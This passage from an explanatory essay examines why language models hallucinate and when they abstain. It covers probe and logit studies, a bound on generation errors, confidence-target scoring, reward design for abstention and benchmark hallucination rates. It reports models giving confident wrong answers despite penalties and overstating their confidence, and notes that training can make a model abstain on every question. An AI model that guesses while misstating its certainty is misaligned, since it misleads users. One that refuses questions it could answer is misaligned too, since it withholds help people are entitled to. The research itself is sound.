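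Most of this information was also present in the output logits. The difference between the "YES" and "NO" logits had an AUC of 0.887, but the "YES" logit was always higher. Raising the threshold for how much higher it had to be before "YES" was accepted increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUCs were 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the logits. Correcting the threshold can therefore do much of what seems to require access to a model's internals.

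The task was logical checking, not factual recall. Villuri and colleagues studied the usual setting, in which a model generates an answer and a probe predicts whether it is right. They found that ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat the probes. A probe's high AUC is therefore weak evidence of hidden self-knowledge unless researchers compare it with such features and with the output logits.

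Sometimes the correct answer is partly available inside the model. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) could decode the correct first token of an answer from the middle layers in a substantial fraction of cases where the model favoured another token. In most of the models tested, strengthening the correct token to the level typical of successful answers put it first in most failures. Yet most of the complete answers were still wrong. This makes it hard to divide facts into known and unknown, because a model can have enough information to start an answer but not to finish it.

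*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability each model gave its chosen answer, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as the question's topic. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to analyse.

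They also changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma. They averaged its internal vectors over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference between the averages to the model's vectors on other questions. Raising confidence reduced abstention and lowering it increased abstention. But they had chosen the two groups by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining, so the difference may contain a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

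The models' stated confidence also predicted abstention, even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Abstention therefore depends partly on something the probabilities of the answer options do not capture.

### Why matching the training text produces errors

Even if a model contains a useful signal of its own ignorance, something has to make the model use that signal. Kalai and colleagues explain errors in base models by comparing generating statements with judging whether they are valid. They show that a model calibrated to its training text cannot be good at generating valid statements if it is bad at judging validity.

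Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The judging test contains equal numbers of statements from an error-free training text and of errors picked at random. The language model takes this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects a share r of the valid test statements and accepts a share a of the errors, its misclassification rate is (r + a)/2. The bound on its error rate in generation then follows in four steps:

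1. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors together hold at least a of the model's probability.
2. Rejected statements make up a share r of the training text. Let δ be the difference between the total probability of accepted statements in the text and in the model. The model must then give rejected statements at least r − δ.
3. Some rejected statements are valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they hold at most |V|/|E|, so rejected errors hold at least r − δ − |V|/|E|.
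4. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test statements and δ is zero, it generates errors at least 19.5% of the time.

For facts without a pattern, the lower bound on the error rate is the share of facts seen only once, as in the earlier birthday estimate, minus corrections. With N examples, the largest correction is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If 20% of birthdays appear only once among 100 million examples, a model with δ = 0 has an error rate of at least about 18%. With the same share but only 10,000 examples, the correction is about 0.9, so the bound is negative and guarantees no minimum error rate.

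A model can avoid these errors when δ is large. For example, a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its probabilities are far from those of the training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that these errors are inevitable only for base models. Later training can move a model away from the frequencies in its training text and towards abstaining when it is likely to be wrong.

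### When answering pays

Whether later training teaches a model to answer "I don't know" depends partly on how developers score its answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for an answer rated fair despite containing false statements.

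They suggest putting a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than the target t, so answering raises the expected score only above that target. The table shows the expected score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

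| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale on which a correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and abstaining earns 0, so the expected score for answering is p − t, where p is the probability of being correct.

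C. K. Chow had worked out essentially the same rule for character-recognition machines in 1957. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, d for rejecting a character and 0 for a correct label. A label with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should reject the character when that exceeds d, or equivalently when p is below 1 − d. Kalai and colleagues' scoring corresponds to a rejection penalty of 1 − t, which gives a threshold of t.

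In selective prediction, a system answers some inputs and declines the rest. Suppose a model has chances of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being right on four questions. If it answers only when the chance is at least 0.75, it answers the first two. It then covers half the questions, with an expected accuracy of 87.5% on those it answers.

Chow's rule requires a calibrated probability of being right, and that probability must account for cases where no listed label is correct. A network that classifies images as cats or dogs may give a fox a 0.95 probability of being a cat, but the network's chance of being right is zero. When a language model answers freely, a single probability that its answer is correct can cover every reason for error, so deciding whether to answer or abstain requires no separate measure of ignorance.

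### Changing the penalty

Stating the penalty does not ensure that a model will act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose λ points for each error, with λ up to 100. Under the rule above, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 99. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

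The researchers also applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether to count its answer. The table shows average scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, for penalties of 10 or more. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model deciding | Score with the rule applied |
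|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

The rule improved every model's score, so failing to abstain caused much of the loss. But all ten models in the full comparison still scored below zero, and a program that never answered would score exactly zero. Their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well.

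These results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that confidence drove abstention, but the instructions differed. In their final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with a stated threshold. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty for errors, and the models had to work out the threshold from it. A model's confidence could therefore influence whether it abstains even if the model does not adjust correctly to the penalty.

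Developers can also put the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the model's answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is above 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.4 would move that threshold to 0.7. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

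The training algorithm can distort this incentive. A common approach samples a group of responses to each question, then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are wrong and the other two abstain. The adjusted reward is 1.73 for each abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer. These values are the same whether abstaining earns slightly more than an error or much more, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap.

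Early in training, many groups contain no correct answer, so abstaining looks better than answering in those groups. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model can then learn to abstain on everything before it finds the correct answers it could give. Once every response in a group is an abstention, they all have the same reward and the model stops learning from that group.

### When abstaining is not the only choice

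A calibrated chance of being right is no longer enough when a model can search, ask a question or learn more. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, the penalty for an error is 3, and the model has a 50% chance of being right on each of two questions: how a fair coin will land tomorrow, and which of two towns a politician was born in. The expected score for answering either question is −1, so the model should abstain on both.

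Now suppose the model can search an encyclopedia but loses 0.1 points for doing so. The search doesn't help with the coin, so the best total after searching is −0.1. For the birthplace, it might raise the chance of being right to 98%, giving an expected score of 0.92 for answering, or 0.82 after deducting the 0.1 points. The model should therefore search only for the birthplace, but its initial probability is 50% for both questions. To choose correctly, it needs to estimate how much a search would change its prediction, which requires distinguishing ignorance from chance.

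Kalai and colleagues describe a question about phones that a model answers for mobile phones when the user meant landlines. More facts about phones would not resolve the uncertainty about what the user meant, but asking the user would. A developer choosing what to train on also needs to know the source of the uncertainty, since more examples help with unlearned facts but not with tosses of a fair coin.

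P(IK) gives a model only part of what it would need here. Its rise from 18% to 78% on the rodeo question shows that it can reflect useful information after a search. But the 18% before the search doesn't indicate whether any document would help.

### How often current models guess

Recent results on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, show how differently deployed models behave when they lack an answer. The benchmark contains 6,000 automatically generated factual questions in six fields. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it by the same amount, and refusals carry no penalty. A score of zero therefore means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

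When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 at maximum effort, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partial answers. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and the high-effort figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

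| Model and setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model the most useful. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate and an accuracy of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. Still, about 87% of the answers it gives are correct.

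The best choice of model depends on the penalty for an error. Compare Fable with an imaginary model that answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest. With a penalty of 1, Fable scores 67 and the imaginary model about 38. If the penalty rises to 9 and neither model changes its behaviour, Fable's score falls to −29 and the imaginary model's to about 18.

The rates also cover different questions. A model with 79% accuracy has only its hardest fifth left, and many of its errors on these may resemble correct recall, which Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect. A less accurate model has more questions left, some of which may involve clearly unfamiliar names. Part of the difference between models could come from this difference in questions rather than from a greater tendency to guess.

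The developers of the leading models have disclosed little about their architectures, so we can't tell whether the models with low rates have a better output layer. Something else may explain the low rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, and changing the effort would not normally change the output layer. The comparison is imperfect, because the figures come from different reports and the benchmark changed in October.

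Controlled experiments are stronger evidence that training can produce differences this large. R-Tuning, for example, made LLaMA 13B refuse nearly all the unanswerable questions it was tested on, while the model still used an ordinary softmax over its vocabulary. The spread among commercial models therefore most likely comes from differences in training and in how readily each model answers when unsure. The published rates cannot rule out a contribution from the output layer, because no one outside the companies can compare versions of these models that differ only in that layer.
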